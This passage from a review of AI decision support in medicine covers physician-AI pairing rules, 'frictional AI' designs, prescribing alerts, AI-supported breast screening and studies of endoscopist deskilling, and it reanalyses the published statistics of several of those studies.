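| Both right | 56 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 14 | 11.2 | 9.8 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 24 | 8.2 | 16.8 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **75.4** | **82.6** |

The rule does better because the second physician recognises most of the cancers and harmless moles that the first one misjudged, whereas the first physician seldom accepts a correction. But this assumes that the two physicians' errors are independent, which is optimistic because dermatologists are likely to misjudge the same moles. In the ten datasets, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% where it was wrong.

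The researchers applied the rule to judgements that people had already made without advice, trying every possible pair of people for each case. They compared the results with those of individuals who had received AI advice. The gains in the medical datasets were modest.

| Dataset | Physicians | Gain over an advised physician, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second physician |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
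| Melanoma, dermatologists | 109 | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin lesions, dermatologists | 20 | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

Two of the four intervals include zero. In the melanoma dataset, dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice, and the rule also did about 3 points better than explained advice.

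Part of the gain comes from the second physician's work. Berger and colleagues compare the rule with a single advised physician. But a hospital willing to pay for a second reader in a fifth to a third of cases could instead assign that reader to cases where an advised physician is unsure. The reanalysis doesn't show which arrangement would be more accurate, or how physicians behave once they know a colleague will settle disagreements. They might take less care over the first reading.

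The rule also misses more of the AI's errors than advised people do. Across all ten datasets, it was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. On these averages, the advantage would disappear if the AI were right in only about 53% of cases. When the first physician makes the same mistake as the AI, the rule accepts the answer without further review.

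Berger and colleagues point out that a human always approves the final choice, since the winning answer has at least one physician's vote. But that physician may not be the one treating the patient. Suppose a dermatologist is convinced that a mole is a melanoma, while the AI and a colleague who has seen only the photograph judge it harmless. The dermatologist is outvoted, even if the patient mentioned something during the visit that justifies a biopsy. The hospital could let the dermatologist overrule the result, but then a physician who knows what the AI advised would again make the final decision.

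## Frictional decision support for orthopaedists and radiologists

Physicians who must record a first answer usually still receive a recommendation afterwards. Federico Cabitza, Chiara Natali and colleagues in Milan have designed decision support that provides less guidance, which they call frictional AI. Some designs show only similar past patients, and others present arguments for two rival diagnoses, so the physician still has to interpret the case.

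### The argument for programmed inefficiency

Software designers mostly treat effort as a fault to remove. Alan Cooper wrote about "cognitive friction" in 1999 mainly with badly designed products in mind. Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger later argued that some friction is worth keeping, and proposed "programmed inefficiencies" built in on purpose. Cabitza's group applied the idea to decision support in 2019. In *Open, Multiple, Adjunct*, Cabitza and Natali explain that they hoped slowing users down would lead them to question the output, look for more conclusive evidence and feel personally responsible for the decision.

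Natali (2024), in *Frictional AI*, argues that professionals should remain critical thinkers who can resist automation bias and keep their skills, "even at a slight cost in efficiency and comfort." Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) give the reasoning behind this in *Never tell me the odds*. They suspect that ready-made answers make physicians dependent on the system and eventually weaken their judgement, and they expect over-reliance to increase as systems become more accurate.

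They describe this as a conjecture that still needs strong empirical confirmation, but think it is prudent to treat it as true until someone disproves it. That puts the burden of proof on ordinary decision support. But withholding a recommendation also has risks, because a physician may miss a fracture that correct advice would have helped them find, and we cannot determine which risk is greater by appealing to prudence alone.

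The right amount of friction is also not obvious. Cabitza and colleagues follow Donald Norman, a writer on design, who held that a task should be hard enough to keep a person's attention but not so hard that it causes frustration and anxiety.

### What the physician sees and does

The Milan group sorts frictional designs into four protocols, each specifying what the system displays and the order in which the physician and the system contribute.

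| Protocol | What the physician sees | What the physician must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Several possible answers with confidence levels, or no answer when the system is too uncertain | Choose among the answers, or decide alone |
| Comparative | Similar past cases with their known diagnoses | Judge which of them the patient really resembles |
| Judicial | Arguments for competing diagnoses | Decide which argument fits the patient better |
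| Adjunct | Advice only after a first answer or a delay | Form a judgement before the advice can influence it |

A cautious system can build its list of answers with conformal prediction, a statistical method. Developers take past cases with known diagnoses and find the score that the system gave the correct diagnosis, or exceeded, in, say, 90% of them. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that reaches this score. The list may have one diagnosis for a clear case and six for a difficult case. It should contain the right answer for about 90% of patients if they resemble the past cases, but this is an average, and the rate may be different for a particular kind of patient.

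The adjunct protocol includes the cognitive forcing functions from the previous section. It sets the order of work, so designers can combine it with any of the other three.

La Rosa and Beretta point out in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that each protocol suits some situations better than others. Adjunct designs may be useless or harmful when a decision is urgent, and a cautious system can mislead people if its confidence estimates are wrong.

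### Similar X-rays instead of a recommendation

The vertebral-fracture study by Cabitza and colleagues combined the adjunct and comparative protocols. Ten orthopaedic spine specialists and six residents each read 18 spinal X-rays in an online questionnaire. They decided whether each X-ray showed a fracture, then rated the difficulty of the case and their confidence.

The software then displayed three similar X-rays with known diagnoses, two with the diagnosis the physician had just given and one with the opposite diagnosis. It gave no recommendation or probability. After comparing the images, the physician gave a final answer and a new confidence rating.

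Cabitza and colleagues call these examples a "pro-hoc" explanation, from a Latin phrase they translate as "instead of that", because the examples replace the advice. An ordinary explanation is post-hoc, meaning it follows the advice and justifies it.

The table shows how the answers changed. The figures for each group follow from the percentages that the researchers report.

| Physicians | First answer correct | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Final answer correct |
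|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialists (180 answers) | 137 (76%) | 10 | 2 | 145 (81%) |
| Residents (108 answers) | 90 (83%) | 1 | 3 | 88 (81%) |
| **All (288 answers)** | **227 (78.8%)** | **11** | **5** | **233 (80.9%)** |

The overall gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.53), and its standardised effect size was 0.05, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The researchers tested the first and final answers as if they came from separate groups of physicians. A test suited to repeated answers would use only the 16 changes. If the examples had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur about 21% of the time.

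Cabitza and colleagues also report a significant benefit on a different measure, the odds of a correct answer with the examples versus without them. The published counts do not support this. They give an odds ratio of 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.71 by the standard formula, and that range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Specialists seem to have benefited more than residents. Six of the ten specialists became more accurate, but none of the residents did. The residents still rated the examples as significantly more useful than the specialists did. They also spent about four minutes longer on the whole task. The researchers take this as a sign of greater commitment, which could explain the residents' better first answers. The residents may have been less willing to revise answers they had worked harder to reach.

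The researchers express the benefit as the number of decisions needed to prevent one error. For all the physicians they give 50, which fits the counts, since six fewer errors in 288 answers is one in 48. For specialists they give six, which does not fit the counts. That rate would mean 30 prevented errors in the specialists' 180 answers, but the specialists corrected only ten errors and made two new ones, a net reduction of one error in about 23 answers. The figure of six comes from a formula that converts a standardised effect size, and it makes the tool look almost four times as useful to specialists as it was.

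Most of the improvement was also in false alarms, the less serious type of error. The published rates imply that half of the X-rays showed a fracture. Between physicians' first and final answers, false alarms fell from 47 to 42 and missed fractures from 14 to 13. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious because the patient may go untreated, whereas further imaging would usually reveal a false alarm.

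### When the examples confirm a mistake

Average confidence rose slightly after physicians saw the examples, but the change was not significant (effect size 0.06). Confidence rose for 64 answers and fell for about 33, a significant imbalance. Only 11 answers improved, so most of the increases came without a correction. Physicians whose first answer was correct had good reason to become more confident, but the design could also reassure those who were wrong, because two of the three examples always shared the physician's first diagnosis. Of the 61 wrong first answers, 50 stayed wrong.

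X-ray 122 shows how this could happen. It has a hard-to-see fracture at the upper front corner of a vertebra. A physician who answers "fracture" gets two similar X-rays with fractures and one without. The researchers say one of these shows the same kind of corner fracture, so the physician can compare the two corners and feel surer of a correct diagnosis.

A physician who answers "no fracture" gets two X-rays without fractures and only one with a fracture. If that answer is wrong, the physician has to notice that the single fracture is a better match than the two healthy spines. The useful corner fracture may not be among the three images. Its label, 122POS2, suggests that it was the second most similar X-ray with a fracture, and the software showed the second one only to physicians who had already answered "fracture". If so, the physicians who missed the fracture never saw the best evidence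 for it. Showing every physician two examples of each diagnosis would avoid the problem.

Similar images can also mislead physicians. X-ray 65 contains a fracture that is difficult to detect without a CT or MRI scan, and the images most like it had no fracture, so a physician who had correctly suspected one might drop the suspicion. X-ray 81 shows a healthy spine, but the image most like it had a fracture, which might lead a physician to order an unnecessary scan. Both errors could happen even if the physician followed the protocol and compared the images carefully.

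### What withholding the recommendation may have cost

Physicians abandoned five of their 227 correct first answers (about 2%), which is a low rate of inappropriate reliance. But the study had no group that received an ordinary recommendation on the same X-rays, so we cannot tell whether leaving out the recommendation lowered the rate.

Berger and colleagues estimated from ten earlier datasets that people adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it contradicted them, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 20% of the time. The table gives a rough comparison by applying these rates to physicians who start at 78.8% accuracy, on the assumption that their errors are unrelated to the system's.

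| Support | Wrong answers corrected, per 100 | Right answers lost, per 100 | Net gain, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar X-rays (observed) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, right 80% of the time (estimated) | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Recommendation, right 90% of the time (estimated) | 6.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

On this estimate, the similar X-rays do about as well as a mediocre system's recommendations and cause fewer new errors. Compared with a good system, they cause about as many new errors and correct far fewer old ones. Friction would then be worthwhile only if it preserved skills, which researchers cannot measure in a single session.

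### Examples meant to create doubt

Cabitza's group had used the same X-rays in an earlier experiment, also with 16 orthopaedists. In that experiment, the physicians did receive a diagnosis from the AI system, along with a heat map. After answering, they saw two similar X-rays to which the system had given the same diagnosis, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other. The aim was to make physicians consider how far they could trust the system on such images.

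Accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, after physicians saw the two examples. They changed about 4% of their answers, more often for the worse than for the better. The more experienced physicians made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes, and they also rated the examples as more useful than the less experienced physicians did.

In the fracture study without recommendations, it was the specialists who improved. A difference between the designs could explain why experience helped in one experiment and not the other, but each result rests on only about a dozen changed answers, so chance could explain it just as well.

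The examples also gave physicians little information about reliability. The system always displayed one success and one failure, whether it was usually right or usually wrong about such images, so a physician could learn that errors were possible but not how common they were. Gurney and colleagues tested a record of performance on similar patients, which would show how often errors occurred.

### Arguments for competing diagnoses

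In a judicial protocol, the physician reads an argument for each of two diagnoses. For a breathless patient, the argument for pneumonia might rest on fever and a cloudy area on the X-ray, and the argument for heart failure on swollen legs and an enlarged heart. The physician cannot simply accept the advice, because it supports both diagnoses.

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes two versions of the protocol. In the "alternative" version, one system presents two diagnoses and the reasons for each, while in the "antagonist" version, two systems each present the case for a different diagnosis. The researchers planned to compare both versions with a single explained recommendation, testing them with medical students and clinicians at the University of Milan. They were still collecting data when they described the plan in 2025, so the paper reports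 no results.

Each participant diagnoses ten written cases, the first five with a single recommendation and the last five with one of the judicial versions. Participants might do better in the second half from practice, or worse because they are tired or the cases are harder. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed order could distort the comparison.

The result will also depend on how often each format includes the right diagnosis, which the published plan does not specify. If the single recommendation is right in four cases out of five, a participant who always accepts it scores 80%. If the two competing diagnoses always include the right one, a participant who picks between them at random scores about 50%. A lower score under the judicial protocol could therefore reflect the loss of a useful recommendation, even if participants thought harder.

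Unlike most experiments, the study also uses a 22-item questionnaire to measure whether participants felt that the system had steered them, that the decision was their own and that they were responsible for its consequences. The answers are directly relevant to the programme's aim of keeping physicians in charge, although people may feel in charge of a decision that the display has shaped.

### Miller's evaluative AI

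Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI" (2023) also removes the recommendation. The physician considers several hypotheses, and the system provides evidence for and against each. For the breathless patient, a physician considering pneumonia would see that the fever supports it and the swollen legs do not. The physician could then consider heart failure the same way.

Cabitza and colleagues count evaluative AI as a form of frictional AI, but the two proposals have different aims. Miller wants software to fit the way people reason when they generate and test hypotheses, and the extra effort is a consequence of that. Cabitza's group adds effort deliberately to prevent complacency. If a better presentation let physicians weigh the same evidence in seconds, the software would still meet Miller's aim, but a strict advocate of friction might worry that the task had become too easy.

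In the judicial protocol, Fregosi and colleagues write each argument to be persuasive and to support its own diagnosis. Evaluative AI instead shows the weaknesses of a hypothesis beside its strengths, so the physician doesn't have to find them in a rival argument. That may matter because written rationales have made people more willing to accept wrong advice in several experiments, and physicians given two persuasive texts could choose a diagnosis based on writing style.

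Neither approach guarantees that physicians weigh the alternatives. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who received five diagnoses with reasons for each benefited less than those who read the reasoning behind a single diagnosis.

### What radiologists wanted

Natali's doctoral research also examined whether radiologists would accept such designs. Elisa Rubegni, Natali and colleagues showed 11 radiologists in the Swiss canton of Ticino two prototypes for reading MRI images. One gave a single diagnosis to accept or reject. The other, based on Miller's idea, offered three or four possible diagnoses, each with short written evidence and example images. Each radiologist read ten cases with each prototype, and the order varied between participants.

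The radiologists thought the version with several diagnoses would fit into their work more easily. They gave it a median rating of 5.0 for fit, compared with 3.4 for the single diagnosis, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also tended to say they would be more likely to use it, but individual answers varied widely. Both versions had a median rating of 4.2 for ease of use, so the radiologists did not seem to find the extra reading a burden.

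These are opinions about a prototype. The researchers did not evaluate diagnostic accuracy or over-reliance, and the radiologists saw still images without the time pressure of a hospital. Seven of the 11 used AI daily, so they were familiar with ordinary tools. The radiologists may have preferred the second prototype because it gave them more information, not because it made them work harder.

Natali also draws on a study of radiologists in two French hospitals, which she conducted with Giulia Anichini and Cabitza. Their interviews give examples of information a radiologist may have that the software lacks. One radiologist described feeling the breast to find out whether a shadow on a mammogram was a soft or hard mass. Another recognised that an area the software had marked as suspicious was scar tissue. But one also said she felt she could skip further examination when the software had not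 flagged something. The British screening readers may have treated the absence of a flag in the same way.

### A pop-up for general practitioners

*Unseen but Influential*, by Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues at the University of Namur in Belgium, tested a much simpler form of friction. Ten general practitioners worked through two written cases in a mock patient record system. They filled in their own notes, then clicked a button to see a diagnosis that GPT-4 had produced in advance, with a short rationale. They could edit the diagnosis before planning treatment.

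Each GP used two versions of the software in random order. One version showed the diagnosis immediately. The other first showed a pop-up warning about the GP's responsibility, then asked whether the GP agreed with the diagnosis.

Seven GPs edited the diagnosis in the version with the pop-up and three in the version without it. Those three edited it in both. Hallaert and colleagues report a significant difference (*p* = 0.0455), but the result depends on only four GPs who behaved differently in the two versions, which is too few for the approximation they used. If the pop-up had no effect, each of these four would have been equally likely to edit in either version. The chance that all four would lean the same way is

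2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%,

which is not significant by the usual standard.

It is also unclear whether the edits were improvements, because the published results include the number of edits but not whether the final diagnoses were right. A GP had checked GPT-4's output beforehand for relevance and realism, so some edits may have replaced good advice.

No GP reported noticing a difference between the versions. Hallaert and colleagues suggest that friction can influence decisions without people noticing. Alternatively, some GPs may have dismissed the warning without reading it. The pupils of the eight GPs with usable recordings widened more with the pop-up, which could indicate greater mental effort, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11).

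Hallaert and colleagues also conclude that the pop-up did not make the software less pleasant to use. But according to their abstract, the GPs completed the user-experience questionnaire only for the version without the pop-up, so the scores cannot support that conclusion.

More troublingly, some GPs accepted diagnoses they disagreed with. The software had already entered the diagnosis in the record, so only correcting it took effort. Hallaert and colleagues recommend against filling in diagnoses by default. That change would remove an incentive to agree without adding another warning.

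### Separating effort from information

One advantage of the Namur study over the Milan studies is that its pop-up added no medical information, so any improvement in the GPs' diagnoses would have been hard to attribute to new evidence. Similar X-rays with known diagnoses do provide evidence. A physician might improve after seeing them because of the comparison itself, because the archive contained a useful image, or because of a second look at the original X-ray. The vertebral-fracture study had no comparison group to distinguish these explanations.

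A larger experiment could do so by asking everyone for a first answer and then randomly assigning physicians to receive:

- nothing, only a request to answer again;
- similar cases with known diagnoses;
- a recommendation;
- a recommendation and similar cases.

If physicians did better with similar cases than with a second look alone, that would suggest the cases help. Comparing these physicians with a group given only a recommendation would show how withholding the recommendation helps or hurts, but some recommendations would have to be wrong. Another group could see the similar cases from the start, to test whether making physicians answer first helps.

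Until such a comparison exists, the case for friction rests on small studies, most of them by the people who proposed it. Natali concluded that friction can reduce inappropriate reliance with an acceptable loss of performance. The fracture study is compatible with that, but it did not compare reliance under friction with reliance under ordinary advice. In the experiment with examples meant to create doubt, more answers changed for the worse than for the better.

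The effect of any design may also fade. La Rosa and Beretta warn that excessive or badly designed friction can frustrate people, and that they may get used to it. A GP who pauses at a warning on the first day may dismiss it unread by the hundredth day, and none of these studies followed anyone for that long. Measuring even the immediate effect requires a large study. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that detecting an accuracy gain as small as theirs would take about 6,000 decisions, or more than 330 physicians reading 18 X-rays each.

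## What added effort costs in time and care

In 2006, two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania began testing a prescribing alert that clinicians could hardly skip. It changed what they prescribed, but the university's ethics board ended the trial early because some patients had gone without drugs they needed. Strom and Schinnar, who had published the trial with colleagues in 2010, summarise it in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). The alert used a fixed rule rather than AI, but unlike the experiments on frictional AI in Milan, the trial added effort to the treatment of real patients.

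### A prescribing alert that was hard to skip

The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, either to keep getting these calls or to get the alert. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

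The alert appeared 194 times, and in 57% of those cases the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, as the researchers wanted. In the group that did not see the alert, it would have appeared 148 times, and clinicians did not reorder the drug in only 13.5% of those cases. Strom and Schinnar say the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure is a reduction in the odds. The share of orders that clinicians repeated fell by about half, from 86.5% to 43%.

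Four patients in the alert group did not get treatment on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as prevention. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial after six months. The board had at first been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding the alert from half of the clinicians was ethical.

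The trial's main measure could not have revealed this problem, because the researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, even when the patient needed it. The alerts involved 52 patients, and if all four delays were among them, about one patient in 13 missed needed treatment. Nobody counted how many bleeds the alert prevented, so Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

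### Why people learn to click through

Most alerts are much easier to dismiss, and clinicians often do so. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, noted that automated warnings about drug interactions had shown only modest benefits because clinicians responded to so few. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), clinicians are especially likely to ignore warnings that seem inconsequential.

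Even with the nearly unskippable alert in Pennsylvania, clinicians still reordered the drug 43% of the time. (The 86.5% in the other group isn't an override rate, because those clinicians saw no alert.) The alert was also rare. Penn Medicine reports that only 342 of the clinicians' 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, about one in 26, triggered an alert or would have done so. Yet the alert worked best in its first three months and then steadily lost some of its effect. Strom and Schinnar suspect that it had begun to wear off. Clinicians who had learned to avoid the combination may also have stopped triggering the alert, so that a larger share of the later alerts went to clinicians with a good reason to prescribe both drugs.

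Clinicians have good reason to ignore some systems. Sánchez reports an independent test of a commercial sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. If checking an alert took two minutes, checking 100 alerts would take 200 minutes and find 12 patients with sepsis, or about 17 minutes per patient. That is little time to spend catching a life-threatening disease, but the other 88 alerts would interrupt clinicians for nothing.

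A prompt to double-check AI advice can have an even lower yield. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases and a prompt appears on every case, at most one prompt in 20 can catch an error. If it is wrong in 1%, 99 out of 100 prompts interrupt a physician who was about to accept correct advice. Dismissing the prompt without checking saves a little time on every case and almost never has visible consequences, so even conscientious people can fall into the habit.

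### What AI saves in breast screening

Hospitals buy AI partly to reduce work, so added effort works against one of their reasons for buying it. The MASAI trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme shows how much work is at stake. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to an AI-supported one. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software marked suspicious findings for them.

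The reading workload fell by 44.2%, according to Sánchez, while the number of cancers detected rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They looked mainly at interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group.

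The news site ecancer described this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The evidence that AI made screening more sensitive is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

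MASAI did not measure over-reliance either. Individual radiologists may have overlooked cancers the AI failed to mark, as the British readers did in the eye-tracking study. If so, other gains in the programme apparently offset the missed cancers.

A 44.2% reduction from two readings per woman leaves an average of about 1.12, so the reduction comes mostly from dropping the second reader. Requiring every radiologist to complete a full reading before seeing the AI's marks would not undo that, but it would add a second look at the image with the marks visible. The table measures workload as the number of full readings, on the assumption that the radiologists' original readings took as long as unaided ones.

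| Length of second look, compared with a full reading | Remaining saving |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 79% | 0% |

Adding a brief second look would preserve most of the saving in radiologists' work, but requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram independently would eliminate it, because the AI was meant to relax that standard. Even a reading done without the AI's marks would not be fully independent, because a radiologist who knows that the AI sends riskier mammograms to two readers can infer, when reading alone, that the AI rated this one low-risk.

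AI does not always save work. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that AI added a negligible nine seconds to the time endoscopists took to withdraw the colonoscope, but led them to remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps. Removing these growths may bring cost and worry without preventing cancer.

### Explanations that save time

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a new version of a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. People finished faster with explanations, even though they had more to read, and their decisions were often more accurate. But explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it. They also did not change how demanding people found the tasks.

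The researchers, including Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI in the same year, concluded that explanations were beneficial overall, though the benefits depended heavily on context. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is to make more correct decisions in less time, but it doesn't support the idea that explanations make people check advice more carefully. The health professionals who used CORONET also agreed with its advice faster when they had an explanation, though the order of the cases could account for that.

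People may have saved time because they understood the problem sooner or because they stopped looking sooner. Stopping early is more likely when an explanation is hard to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues give the example of a reading-comprehension question, where a written explanation can take about as much effort as the passage, so people may accept the answer without checking it.

### The price of a 30-second step

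Suppose a hospital requires physicians to pause for 30 seconds before accepting a decision support system's advice. Over 1,000 cases, the pauses add up to 8.3 hours. If the advice is wrong in 5% of cases, or 50 in total, and the pause cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 25%, it prevents 7.5 errors. Each error prevented takes about 1.1 hours of physicians' time.

In general, if *t* is the time the step takes per case, *e* is the share of advice that is wrong and *r* is the reduction in acceptance of wrong advice, then

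time per error prevented = *t* / (*e* × *r*).

If only 1% of the advice is wrong, the same step prevents 1.5 errors, and preventing each one takes about 5.6 hours. A hospital might still accept that to avoid a missed cancer, but probably not to avoid an unnecessary blood test. The formula also assumes that a physician who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, fewer than half of the rejections of wrong advice led to a correct diagnosis. If half of them do, the time needed to prevent each error doubles to 2.2 and 11.1 hours.

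The step may also make physicians reject correct advice, which is a larger problem. Far more advice is correct than wrong, so even a slight drop in how often physicians accept correct advice matters. The next table shows the net number of errors prevented, assuming that every rejection of correct advice causes an error and every rejection of wrong advice prevents one.

| Drop in acceptance of right advice | Net errors prevented, 5% of advice wrong | Net errors prevented, 1% of advice wrong |
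|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Half a point | 2.8 | −3.5 |
| One point | −2.0 | −8.4 |

If 5% of the advice is wrong, the step stops reducing errors overall once acceptance of right advice drops by 0.8 percentage points. If 1% is wrong, a drop of 0.15 points is enough, and no experiment described so far could have detected a drop that small. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing designs lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. A step with the same effect here would reduce errors overall only if the system were wrong in at least a quarter of cases, as the AI was in their experiment.

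Suppose the software marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, the step is added only to those, and they include 35 of the 50 cases with wrong advice. The pauses now take 1.7 hours and prevent 5.3 errors, or about 19 minutes per error prevented. They affect only 165 cases with right advice, so a one-point drop in acceptance of that advice would lose fewer than two correct answers. Acceptance would have to fall by more than three points to cancel the benefit.

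If the software marked 200 cases at random instead, only ten of them would have wrong advice, and preventing each error would again take 1.1 hours. Even with the better marking, 15 cases with wrong advice go unmarked and get no added scrutiny.

Another option is to add the pause only when the physician and the system disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose physicians are right 90% of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the system's. They would then disagree with the system in 140 of the 1,000 cases. Pausing on those takes 1.2 hours and could prevent the same 7.5 errors, since physicians can give up a right answer for the system's wrong one only when the two disagree. But someone must record the physician's first answer in every case. If that takes 10 seconds, the total rises to 3.9 hours, about half the time needed to pause on every case.

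However, requiring a pause only when the physician and the system disagree does little to protect correct advice. The system is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, so most of the pauses occur when the physician should accept its advice. There is also no pause when the physician and the system make the same mistake.

These calculations leave out what else the physician could have done with the time. An hour per error seems reasonable in a quiet clinic, but in a crowded emergency department it might delay treatment for several people. As in Pennsylvania, a count of how often physicians followed the advice would not show that harm.

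### Whether effort preserves skill

Advocates of friction also argue that it preserves physicians' skills, a benefit that would justify a greater loss of time and care than the example suggests. The evidence that these skills are at risk comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

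In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same 19 endoscopists performed without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

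The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or work without it, so other changes that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of eligible examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued that fatigue or haste might explain the result. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

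The AI-assisted examinations give some support to his doubts. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% recorded before AI was introduced. If AI helps endoscopists find adenomas, as randomised trials suggest, one would expect a rate above 28.4% unless something else had lowered detection in both groups. Busier clinics or different patients could have done so. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but many records lacked the reason for the examination. The endoscopists could also have become less watchful whether the software was on or off.

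If using AI has made physicians worse at working without it, randomised trials may exaggerate its benefits. In Poland, AI seems to have raised detection by 2.9 percentage points compared with examinations without AI in the same months, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced.

The decline also varied by endoscopist and centre. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the women account for nearly two-thirds of the overall drop. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest before AI was introduced, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

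Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed in a letter calling the effect "skill reallocation". Endoscopists who trust the software to spot polyps may spend more of their attention on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They argued that this is harmful only if hospitals let the old skill lapse, so they recommended regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

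A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
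|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced group improved while using AI. In an analysis that allowed for differences between endoscopists but not between patients, their results after AI were almost the same as before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested endoscopists after the software was removed, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The Polish decline could therefore come from a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which fades once the software is gone.

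The Norwegian study also has gaps. It had no group that never used AI, and the inexperienced endoscopists had well over a year between the first and last phases to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced endoscopists, who most resemble those in Poland, the results are still compatible with a drop of about five points. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though ordinary practice could have hidden a loss there too.

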